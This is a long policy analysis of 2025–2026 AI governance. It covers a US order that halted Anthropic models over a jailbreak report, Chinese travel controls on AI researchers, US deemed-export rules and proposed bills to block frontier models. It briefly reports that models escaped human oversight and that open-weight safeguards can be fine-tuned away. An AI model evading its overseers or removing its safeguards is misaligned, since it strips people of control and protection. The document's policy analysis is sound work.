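Many people who disagree about AI policy think this growth of power happened partly because there was no licensing law. Officials believed they had an urgent problem and had no statute designed for it, so they used the closest thing they could find. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have no alternative to secret one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

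Anthropic took a similar view. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He thought the government should be able to block a model that such tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. When the order came, the company complained about the process and repeated its support for giving the government that power by statute.

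If Congress had passed such a statute in 2025, then on 12 June an official would have had to give Anthropic the jailbreak report, explain which legal standard the model failed, and perhaps defend the decision before a judge within a week. The government might still have stopped Fable, and might have been right to. But Legion would have known where to object, and OpenAI could have compared GPT-5.6 with a published standard instead of guessing from what had happened to Anthropic.

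The Pentagon dispute shows that a statute can offer only limited protection. Congress had passed a statute that defined supply-chain risks and set out a procedure. Hegseth used it against a company that did not meet the definition, and his department later conceded that it had made procedural errors. The statute did not stop him in February, and by the time Lin could enforce it in August, six months had passed. That is longer than the usual gap between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

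A licensing law could also leave the export power intact. The June order preserved agencies' existing authority in a clause with standard wording, and a bill could easily include a similar one. Officials who found the licensing procedure too slow, or expected to lose in court, could then send an is-informed letter instead. In that case, the law would add a second way to stop a model without removing the first.

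The episode changes the slippery-slope calculation for a licensing law mainly by raising the starting risk. The earlier example put the chance of a broad, harmful rule at 5% without a licence and 12% with one. Suppose the harmful outcome is now unchecked official control over releases, with a 30% chance after June even if Congress does nothing, and a loss of 100 units as before. If a statute with public standards and court review replaced the informal system and cut the chance to 25%, a licence worth 10 units on its own would have a net value of 15. If the statute only added a new power to the existing ones and raised the chance to 37%, the net value would be 3.

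## Controls on AI researchers' jobs and travel, 2025 and 2026

The export order of June 2026 restricted two AI models and thereby barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from their own company's work. A government that wants to keep AI knowledge from its rivals may also try to control the people who have it. China now reportedly requires some researchers to ask permission before traveling. The United States has no such rule, but its export law limits what foreign employees may see at work.

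### China's travel controls

In early 2025 Chinese officials advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Timsina's (2025) Reuters article, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Executives who travelled anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, once home, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that a foreign government would detain one as a bargaining chip. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reported warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, but no official ban.

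The same month, the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees no longer had their passports. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China* reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding them. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. A company might hold passports because it fears losing staff to competitors, so this report is weaker evidence of government policy than the travel advice.

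By May 2026, staff doing strategically important AI work at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China had long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, but including private firms was unusual. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips, but not necessarily get approval for them.

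Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report of the travel restrictions (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026), and the industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carries a fuller version of the report, which says officials list people for their importance to the country and not just for their seniority or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people are on the list, how senior they are or which roles officials might add, so any later report that gives a precise threshold needs its own source. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says researchers at several private companies are surrendering their passports, but Bloomberg described that practice only at state-owned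 companies.

One part of the system, the rules on exit bans, is public. On 31 July, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced new rules that took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, in the translation published as Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials may bar a citizen from leaving China if a breach of export-control or technology-transfer rules may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

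If an engineer in Hangzhou sent a controlled training method to a company in Singapore without a licence, officials could use Article 4 of the regulation to stop the engineer from leaving China. According to the lawyers Song and Guan, the article does not allow a ban based solely on someone's job or employer, so officials could not use it against a colleague who had broken no rule. Song and Guan also say the regulation creates no new system of exit approval, so the approvals that Bloomberg described must have some other basis. They still advise AI researchers to take care before travelling, since a conversation or remote access to a file might count as a transfer of controlled technology.

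The regulation may have partly formalised what officials were already doing. In March, they reportedly barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they examined its sale to Meta. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC, says the new rules provide a clear legal basis for such bans. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) that officials can define the offences vaguely and that outsiders will learn how far the power extends only from actual cases.

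In late September Bloomberg reported that officials had told some AI and semiconductor executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays Bloomberg's cautions that this was not a total ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted person's family. Bloomberg's sources expected Beijing to restrict more people over time. If these reports are accurate, China went from advising researchers about travel to requiring approval for their relatives' trips in about a year and a half.

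### What a foreign employee may see in the United States

A researcher at a private American AI company can travel abroad without government permission. But under the deemed-export rule, the company may need a licence before it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, even in an office in San Francisco. Showing the employee a document that reveals the technology counts as a release, as does explaining it in a meeting or an email. US permanent residents are exempt. For other foreign employees, the Commerce Department goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

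Upadhyay (2026) explains in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that before an engineer starts work on an H-1B visa, the employer must state on the visa form either that it needs no export licence to give this person access to controlled technology or that it will get one first. A mistake can lead to a civil fine of about $374,000 or more per violation, and a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

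Most work at an AI company needs no licence, because the export control list has had no general category for AI models since the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. But Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that some answers from a frontier model are themselves controlled technology. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help build a chemical weapon might receive such an answer, and the company can't know beforehand which question will produce it.

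A company that needs a licence applies for one named person and attaches a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the person will pass the technology on. They can require particular safeguards as a condition of approval. Until they decide, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work. An engineer can therefore lose a project because of a slow decision, much as a company can lose a launch because of a slow release licence.

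The rules affect Chinese nationals most. The Commerce Department's rules let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers China, the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. The State Department's separate rules on military technology are stricter, because its policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A company can't always tell in advance which set of rules will cover a model's answer. Just Security therefore expects that companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons tests, while letting them use the models for other work.

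### Two signals from Washington in one month

Before President Trump signed the executive order of 2 June, some officials suggested a much broader restriction, which would have barred foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. The Information reported that industry objections kept this out of the order.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department's letter had much the same effect at Anthropic, whose foreign employees waited two weeks for an exemption. There is no public evidence that officials wrote the letter to revive the idea they had dropped. But their control on a model had restricted staff too, without anyone having to defend a rule about staff.

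National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before the letter, suggested a different approach. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, which could include helping them vet their staff. This help would be most useful to a company that wanted to keep its foreign researchers on sensitive work, though the memorandum did not guarantee those researchers any access.

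### How many researchers a ban would exclude

Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Just Security. The research group MacroPolo counts authors at major AI conferences by where they took their first degree. Just Security reports MacroPolo's figure as 38% from Chinese universities among researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and similar conferences, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo also reported 38% in an older edition of its count, but for a narrower group, top-tier researchers at American institutions, so writers who cite the 38% figure may mean either group.

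In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, but give no source. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own best models.

Many people born abroad are no longer foreign nationals under export law, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose 700 of a company's 1,000 engineers were born abroad, and 400 of those are now American citizens or permanent residents. A ban would exclude the other 300, or 30% of the engineers. Losing them could still cripple the company, especially if they included the only people who understood some part of the training system. Companies don't publish the real proportion, so nobody outside them knows it.

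A ban would also affect people who haven't moved yet. A graduate student choosing between Stanford and Beijing might reasonably avoid a country where a letter could end their access to their own work overnight. China is recruiting such people, including leading foreign researchers with no ties to China. A restriction meant to keep knowledge from China could therefore lead some of the people who have that knowledge to move there, as may have happened with Qian Xuesen in 1955.

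### Matching checks to access

AI companies have good reasons to check who does their most sensitive work. Their internal models are usually more capable than the public versions and have fewer restrictions. Someone who can copy a model's weights could give the whole model to a rival. Foreign governments may also pressure employees. China reportedly questions some of its AI researchers after trips abroad, and it could also question a Chinese citizen who works in California and comes home to visit family.

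Aerospace and semiconductor companies have handled similar risks for decades with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. The usual plan records who opened which file, but an AI company would have to adapt it because a model can generate controlled information that isn't in any file. Just Security recommends recording employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers, and varying the checks on staff according to what each person can access.

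| Role | What could go wrong | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | Little more than a customer could do | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Testers of unreleased models | They obtain controlled information about weapons or hacking | A review of travel, contacts and financial ties abroad |
| People who can move weights or disable safeguards | They give away or unlock a whole model | A detailed questionnaire, a review of foreign influence and finances, and continuous checks |

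A Brazilian designer hired to work on the layout of a chat app would pass the first check and start work. The company would not need or receive any information about the designer's friends or bank account.

A Chinese biologist who tests unreleased models is a harder case. The company may need a licence if the tests could produce information that the Commerce Department controls, even if it has reviewed the biologist's contacts and found nothing worrying. If the tests could produce military data, the company would have to move the biologist to other work, such as testing whether the model deceives its users. Vetting can't solve this problem because the law depends on nationality.

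The law may require too little when an engineer can copy a model's weights. An exception might remove the need for a licence if the engineer is British, and the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to Americans. Yet either engineer could have large debts or a secret arrangement with a foreign government, and a company that checked only its Chinese staff would miss this. The military export rules partly address the problem. For certain transfers, nationality alone is no bar, and employers can screen people for "substantive contacts" with particular countries.

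Deeper vetting could weaken legal protections for the people who undergo it. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined roles.

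Either change could leave an engineer without a job and without an explanation. Some assessments will be wrong, perhaps because two people have the same name or an investigator misunderstood a family visit. An independent reviewer with access to the secret material could catch some of these mistakes without showing the material to the engineer.

### Why controls on people are different

Researchers can't forget a training method or easily change nationality, so restrictions on them are harder to adapt to than a ban on releasing one model, when the company can still sell others. These restrictions can also affect researchers' lives outside work. An engineer on a work visa who loses a job over a refused licence may have to leave the country, along with a spouse and children who had no connection to the technology.

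Losing access to a model is still much less serious than losing the right to leave a country. Under the American rule, the engineer can resign, join a university or go home. Under the Chinese approval system, resigning might not lift the travel restrictions, since officials reportedly put people on the list for their importance to the country. The Supreme Court's Cold War passport rulings protect Americans' freedom to travel, but they give nobody a right to see a company's secrets. Someone can therefore consistently support vetting people who handle weights while opposing exit permits.

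### Whether product controls lead to controls on people

Critics of licensing could point out that China's model filing rules came before its travel controls, as we would expect if the first had led to the second. The government has regulated generative AI since 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and file their models with a regulator before offering them to the public, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The travel advice came in early 2025 and the approvals in 2026.

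China's existing restrictions on nuclear scientists and state executives explain its travel controls on AI researchers better than its review of public chatbots does. Officials already had those restrictions as a model, and they feared leaks, which reviewing chatbots does little to prevent. The European Union is also phasing in duties for developers of powerful models, and it hasn't made researchers ask permission to travel.

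China has also restricted exports of some AI technologies, including speech recognition and personalised recommendation algorithms, since August 2020. A critic could say these product controls led to the travel controls, though the travel advice came more than four years later. Officials proposed broader export controls only after they had restricted researchers' travel. In July 2026 they were still discussing whether to limit foreign access to the best models and treat AI leaks as a national security offence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). In October they proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs, so the proposal was narrower in that respect than the American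 letter of June. DeepSeek and MiniMax had also completed a registration process for releasing models openly abroad.

The October proposal could nevertheless widen the controls on people. Article 4 applies to breaches of export rules, so each technology that officials add to the export list gives them another ground for an exit ban. An engineer who described a newly listed technique to a foreign colleague might then be unable to leave China, even with no change to the travel regulation.

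American export law links controls on products to controls on people more directly. The deemed-export rule has applied to employees for decades, so when a company's technology becomes controlled, the company must immediately consider whether its foreign staff can still work with it. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China and, in the same package of rules, required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips there, which limited where they could work. But these powers have not led to a general requirement for American scientists to ask permission to travel.

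The evidence therefore supports a link between controls on people and efforts to keep knowledge from foreign rivals. It offers much less support for the fear that a licence meant to stop unsafe public releases would lead to controls on people, because an official can test a model for safety without deciding where its developers may live. Such a licence could still affect employees if it required developers to protect their weights from theft, as Smith's 2024 proposal would. Companies would then probably have to vet the staff who handle the weights, and the wording of the requirement could determine whether they judged engineers by their contacts and conduct or by their nationality.

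## Bills that would let the government block AI models, June to December 2026

Whether a licensing law applies to an AI company's staff depends on how Congress words it. Between June and December 2026, members of Congress published at least six proposals for governing frontier models and Anthropic circulated another, none of which is law. Most would let a developer release a model unless an official or a court intervened, but one would require the developer to wait for approval.

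### From safety reports to shutdown orders

The earliest proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such an override. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

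In exchange, federal law would have required developers to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by organisations that CAISI licensed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some in the industry objected to the audits and to the amount of data they would have to share.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It reused many of the June draft's terms, which Rep. Trahan's office lists in its *Section-by-Section Summary*. But it would give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

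The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would require the largest developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, defended it by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The comparison works for a model on a company's own servers. But a developer that publishes weights can't shut down other people's copies, so officials who interpreted the duty strictly could treat publication as a breach. They could avoid this by applying the duty only to systems the developer runs itself.

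### What the July FRONTIER text says

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the emergency power in more than fifteen pages. Its main terms are these:

| Question | July text |
|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What triggers a block? | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary, who must consult an under secretary but can overrule them |
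| What must officials prove? | At a hearing, that "adequate evidence" supports the order |
| How long does a block last? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time, with no limit on renewals |
| When can a court review it? | After a final order, or at any time if the claim is constitutional |
| What about open weights? | The text neither exempts nor bans them |
| Who may widen the scope? | Only Congress can lower the thresholds, though officials may raise them |
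| Does the power expire? | No, but each order does |

Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on a company on 1 March. Commerce can skip the usual warning if the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for one. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and the Secretary would have to renew it three times, with a new written finding each time, to keep the model blocked for a full year.

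No court can hear an ordinary challenge until there is a final order, and there will never be one if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse. The 18-day stop that Commerce imposed on Anthropic's models in June was short enough to fit within a provisional order. The bill requires the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and bars repeating a provisional order without materially different facts, but a company could still lose 45 days of sales without a judge ever ruling on whether the order was lawful.

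A court reviewing a final order may overturn it only if the decision was arbitrary, unlawful or an abuse of discretion. The judge would decide whether the Secretary acted reasonably on the evidence, which is an easier test to meet than whether the Secretary was right. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

### What counts as imminent

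The bill sets a high threshold for the size of the harm (50 casualties or $1 billion) but a much looser one for when the harm must be expected. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm on that scale. The risk must therefore be present or impending, but the disaster itself could be years away. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so if a model had a 2% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon by 2035, a Secretary could argue that the risk already exists.

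A judge might refuse to interpret "imminent" so loosely. But supporters have reason to want some latitude, because no one can recall a published model, and its worst use may come long after release. If officials had to show that an attack was weeks away, they could rarely stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights.

The bill is stricter about which agencies may act. It makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once over an order that bypassed the procedure. In June, however, Commerce wrote that Anthropic's models might reach foreign military-intelligence users. An official who gave that reason again could claim that the restriction was not based on catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to convince a court that it was.

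The thresholds are the clearest protection against expansion. Officials may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so they could not cover smaller models by halving the compute threshold. But a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would stay outside the law until Congress acted, and better training methods make such models more likely.

Another clause already looks a little like a licence. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has paid a fee and has a disclosure statement "filed with" the under secretary. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and it needs no approval. If a later Congress changed "filed with" to "approved by", developers would need a licence to develop a frontier model as well as to release it.

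### Auditors and an office with little behind it

The July bill would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an auditor licensed under the bill. The auditor would report at least every six months and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the bill, an auditor could lose its licence if it verified a model that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the fault and recommended a remedy. This gives auditors a reason to warn early, perhaps too early. But developers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor known for raising alarms might lose clients. The bill tries to reduce this pressure with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report from Congress's own auditors on whether the AI auditing industry is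 independent.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong analysis, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would implement it. The bill has the Commerce Secretary appoint an under secretary, but mostly leaves staffing and funding to others. If the office were understaffed, its audits might be weak, but developers could keep releasing models. Under a law that required approval before release, the same shortage would delay finished models.

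### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in court. The evaluators who supplied the evidence would have to register but would not need a licence.

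Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the court requirement could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He has a point, since in June Commerce needed only a letter to stop one. But federal judges sometimes issue temporary orders the same day a party asks, and officials with good evidence could seek one before a launch. The requirement is riskier for open weights, because thousands of people may have the file if the judge takes even a day too long.

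Hashim also fears that Anthropic's bill would reduce the pressure on Congress and so prevent stronger regulation later. This reverses the usual slippery-slope argument, because here a narrow rule makes a broad one less likely. Someone who fears broad licensing could accept the same forecast and see it as a reason to support the bill.

The company had reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost two products over a letter and the Pentagon had punished it unlawfully. It also had a commercial interest in keeping its models on sale. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its bill that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

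### Approval first, or tests from inside

Two stronger proposals appeared at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would forbid the release of an advanced model until the government approved it. The bill would in effect put into law the informal approvals that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) treats as de facto licensing. According to Hashim and colleagues, independent organisations would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would supervise them.

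The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even to their own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests suggest that a finished model might help people attack hospital software, but experts disagree. Under MONITOR, the model can't be released until someone is willing to approve it. Under FRONTIER, the company can release it, but the Secretary can stop it the same day on a preliminary determination. Under Anthropic's draft, it stays on sale until Commerce convinces a judge to block it. Under SAFE, evaluators would probably have found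 the problem months earlier, while the company was still deciding whether to let its own programmers use the model.

| Proposal | What can stop a release? | Who decides? | Status on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | It relies mainly on reports, audits and fines | CAISI and licensed auditors | Discussion draft, followed by FRONTIER |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | An order against a risky model | The government | Introduced in the House |
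| FRONTIER Act (July) | An emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Proof of an imminent risk | A court | Not introduced; under revision |
| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | A government block | Commerce | Proposed by Trahan, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Lack of approval | A Commerce regulator | Introduced in the Senate |
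| SAFE AI Act (December) | Failure to meet a standard, or an emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

Embedded evaluators could make decisions fairer as well as stricter. In June the government acted on a report from one of Anthropic's business partners, and the government and Anthropic never agreed on what the jailbreak could do. An evaluator who had worked with the model for months could have settled much of that disagreement. But embedded evaluators would also let the government continuously monitor unreleased research, which would make later rules easier to enforce, just as a gun register makes confiscation easier in Volokh's example.

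### Limits on how fast models improve

SAFE would regulate much more than model releases. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

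A limit on growth addresses a danger that a release licence would miss. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a company's internal models could improve faster than anyone can test them, and one could cause serious harm before the company applied to release anything. The limit could give testers time to catch up.

But growth in capabilities has no agreed unit. Suppose a new model's exam score rises from 50% to 60%, while the longest software task it can finish grows from 10 hours to 20. A 50% limit on growth would allow the exam gain but prohibit the software gain. Whoever chose the test would therefore control the pace of research. Computing power would be easier to measure, but limiting it would also restrain work that has nothing to do with dangerous abilities.

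"Inputs" is the broader word, since in ordinary English it covers researchers' work as well as computing power and training data. Nothing suggests that the sponsors want to ration engineers' hours, but the phrase alone does not rule it out. People who fear government control over what may be built can therefore object without a slippery-slope argument. Schauer's distinction applies here, because if a power is too broad from the start, the remedy is to reword it.

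### Would SAFE end open-weight release?

The SAFE AI Act provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe don't include a ban on releasing open-weight models, although one objection to the act is that it would end such releases. The clauses they quote on growth and oversight don't mention published weights. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) doesn't propose a ban either, but it does propose emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

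Even so, the safety standards could have that effect. If CAISI tested a model with its safeguards in place, an open-weight model could pass like any other. If CAISI required the safeguards to survive fine-tuning, probably no highly capable open-weight model could pass, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. CAISI could instead test whether the altered model is more dangerous than those already available for download. Thinking Machines used that test for Inkling, which passed.

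Liability could also discourage publication. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage for which its developer must pay. The expected cost is $1 million a year. A company that hosts the model can end the risk by switching it off, but published copies may circulate for ten years, which would bring the expected cost to $10 million. The developer's risk depends heavily on whether it stays liable after a stranger has altered the model. The objection is therefore a reasonable warning about how officials and courts could apply SAFE, though it is wrong to call SAFE an outright ban.

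The July text of FRONTIER lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that published the weights of a model it had previously hosted would normally need to issue a new safety report, but not to seek approval. An emergency order could forbid publication. If the weights were already public, the order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted "in concert" with it. A student who had downloaded the weights independently would probably be safe. A hosting site that kept distributing them after officials sent it the order would be less sure of its legal position, and with penalties of $10 million a day, it would probably delete them without waiting for a court.

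The same bill is unclear about whether officials must consider what foreign models already offer when they assess an American one. A model's help with a weapon is a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available", which suggests that an American model no more useful than a downloadable Chinese one wouldn't qualify. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. Officials could cite that limit to restrict an American model for giving an answer that anyone can already get from Kimi K3.

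### Where each proposal could grow

The middle column below lists the part of each proposal that later officials or legislators could most easily extend, and the right column lists the part that would do most to stop them.

| Proposal | Most open to expansion | Best protection against it |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Audits, because Congress could later make passing one a condition of release | The three-year limit on the override of state laws, which makes Congress return to the subject |
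| AI Kill Switch Act | The duty to maintain a shutdown system, which officials could use against lesser dangers | A model stays available until the government acts |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The definition of an imminent risk | Officials can't lower the thresholds |
| Anthropic's draft | Cyberattacks as a ground for blocking, since most strong coding models could help with one | Proof in court |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards for officials to tighten |
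| MONITOR Act | Approval, to which officials could attach new conditions | Evaluation by independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Limits on "inputs" | An emergency power reserved for serious and immediate danger |

Supporters of the law would also see some of these protections as weakening it. Without binding standards in the FRONTIER Act, officials would have none to tighten, but also none to enforce against a careless company.

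Under the July FRONTIER text, an emergency order naming a model also covers modified versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs. A rule of construction, a clause meant to prevent misreading, preserves the Secretary's authority to add other models by amending the order. The Secretary could cite this clause to extend an order about one model to a company's whole range, though the company could argue that each addition needs its own finding of danger.

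### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are milder. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. California is still implementing SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere.

The federal drafts borrowed heavily from these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft closely tracked them on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as California's SB 53, 50 people and $1 billion, and may have taken them from it. The figures help determine what a company must disclose under SB 53, but in Anthropic's draft and FRONTIER they help determine when the government may stop a model.

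This is a small example of a broader rule reusing parts of a narrow one. The borrowed figures also keep the broader power fairly narrow, because few incidents injure 50 people. FRONTIER sets a lower standard for reporting incidents than for blocking models. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident, including the theft of a model's weights, require no harm.

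State penalties are small. State laws cap a company's total liability for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The June federal draft would have allowed $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, ten times the highest state cap. For a developer that spends $10 billion on AI in three years, $3 million is 0.03% of that spending. A state law may still influence such a company through bad publicity, or by giving investors and customers evidence that the company broke its promises.

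### The safety groups' objection

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that transparency would remain inadequate without binding federal standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks. They cited incidents that summer in which models had escaped human oversight. They asked for the government instead of companies to set safety standards, for mandatory independent audits, and for states to be free to go further.

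The groups' main argument against disclosure is sound but limited. A company can obey the law by publishing a weak safety plan and following it. Outsiders can criticize the plan but can't make the company write a better one. The July FRONTIER bill partly addressed this problem by letting the under secretary set minimum requirements for safety plans. Of the three main December proposals, SAFE comes closest to what the groups wanted, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding standards.

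The letter does not ask for a licence. Congress could set a standard for models and fine companies that release models that fail it, as it does with many consumer products, without requiring approval before release. Opponents of licensing could accept this for hosted models, since officials could still stop a model that failed the standard. With open weights, a fine after publication would come too late to prevent misuse, so a standard for them may need a check before release.

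The July bill would have used preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, to stop states from requiring developers to obtain a certificate or other approval, on grounds of catastrophic risk, before releasing a model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that bill names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. None of the three main December proposals overrides stronger state laws. This protects the public if the federal rule turns out too weak, but a narrow federal law would not prevent a broad state one. A developer that sells nationally would then have to satisfy the strictest large state.

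### Prospects in Congress

The proposals became stricter between June and December, although Congress had passed none of them. The shift from audits to approval and limits on growth therefore did not follow from an earlier, narrower law. New models and security incidents are a more likely explanation, and Trahan cited Mythos. This gives some support to the argument that delay invites harsher rules, but a bill is much easier to write than to pass, and Anthropic's October draft moved toward looser rules.

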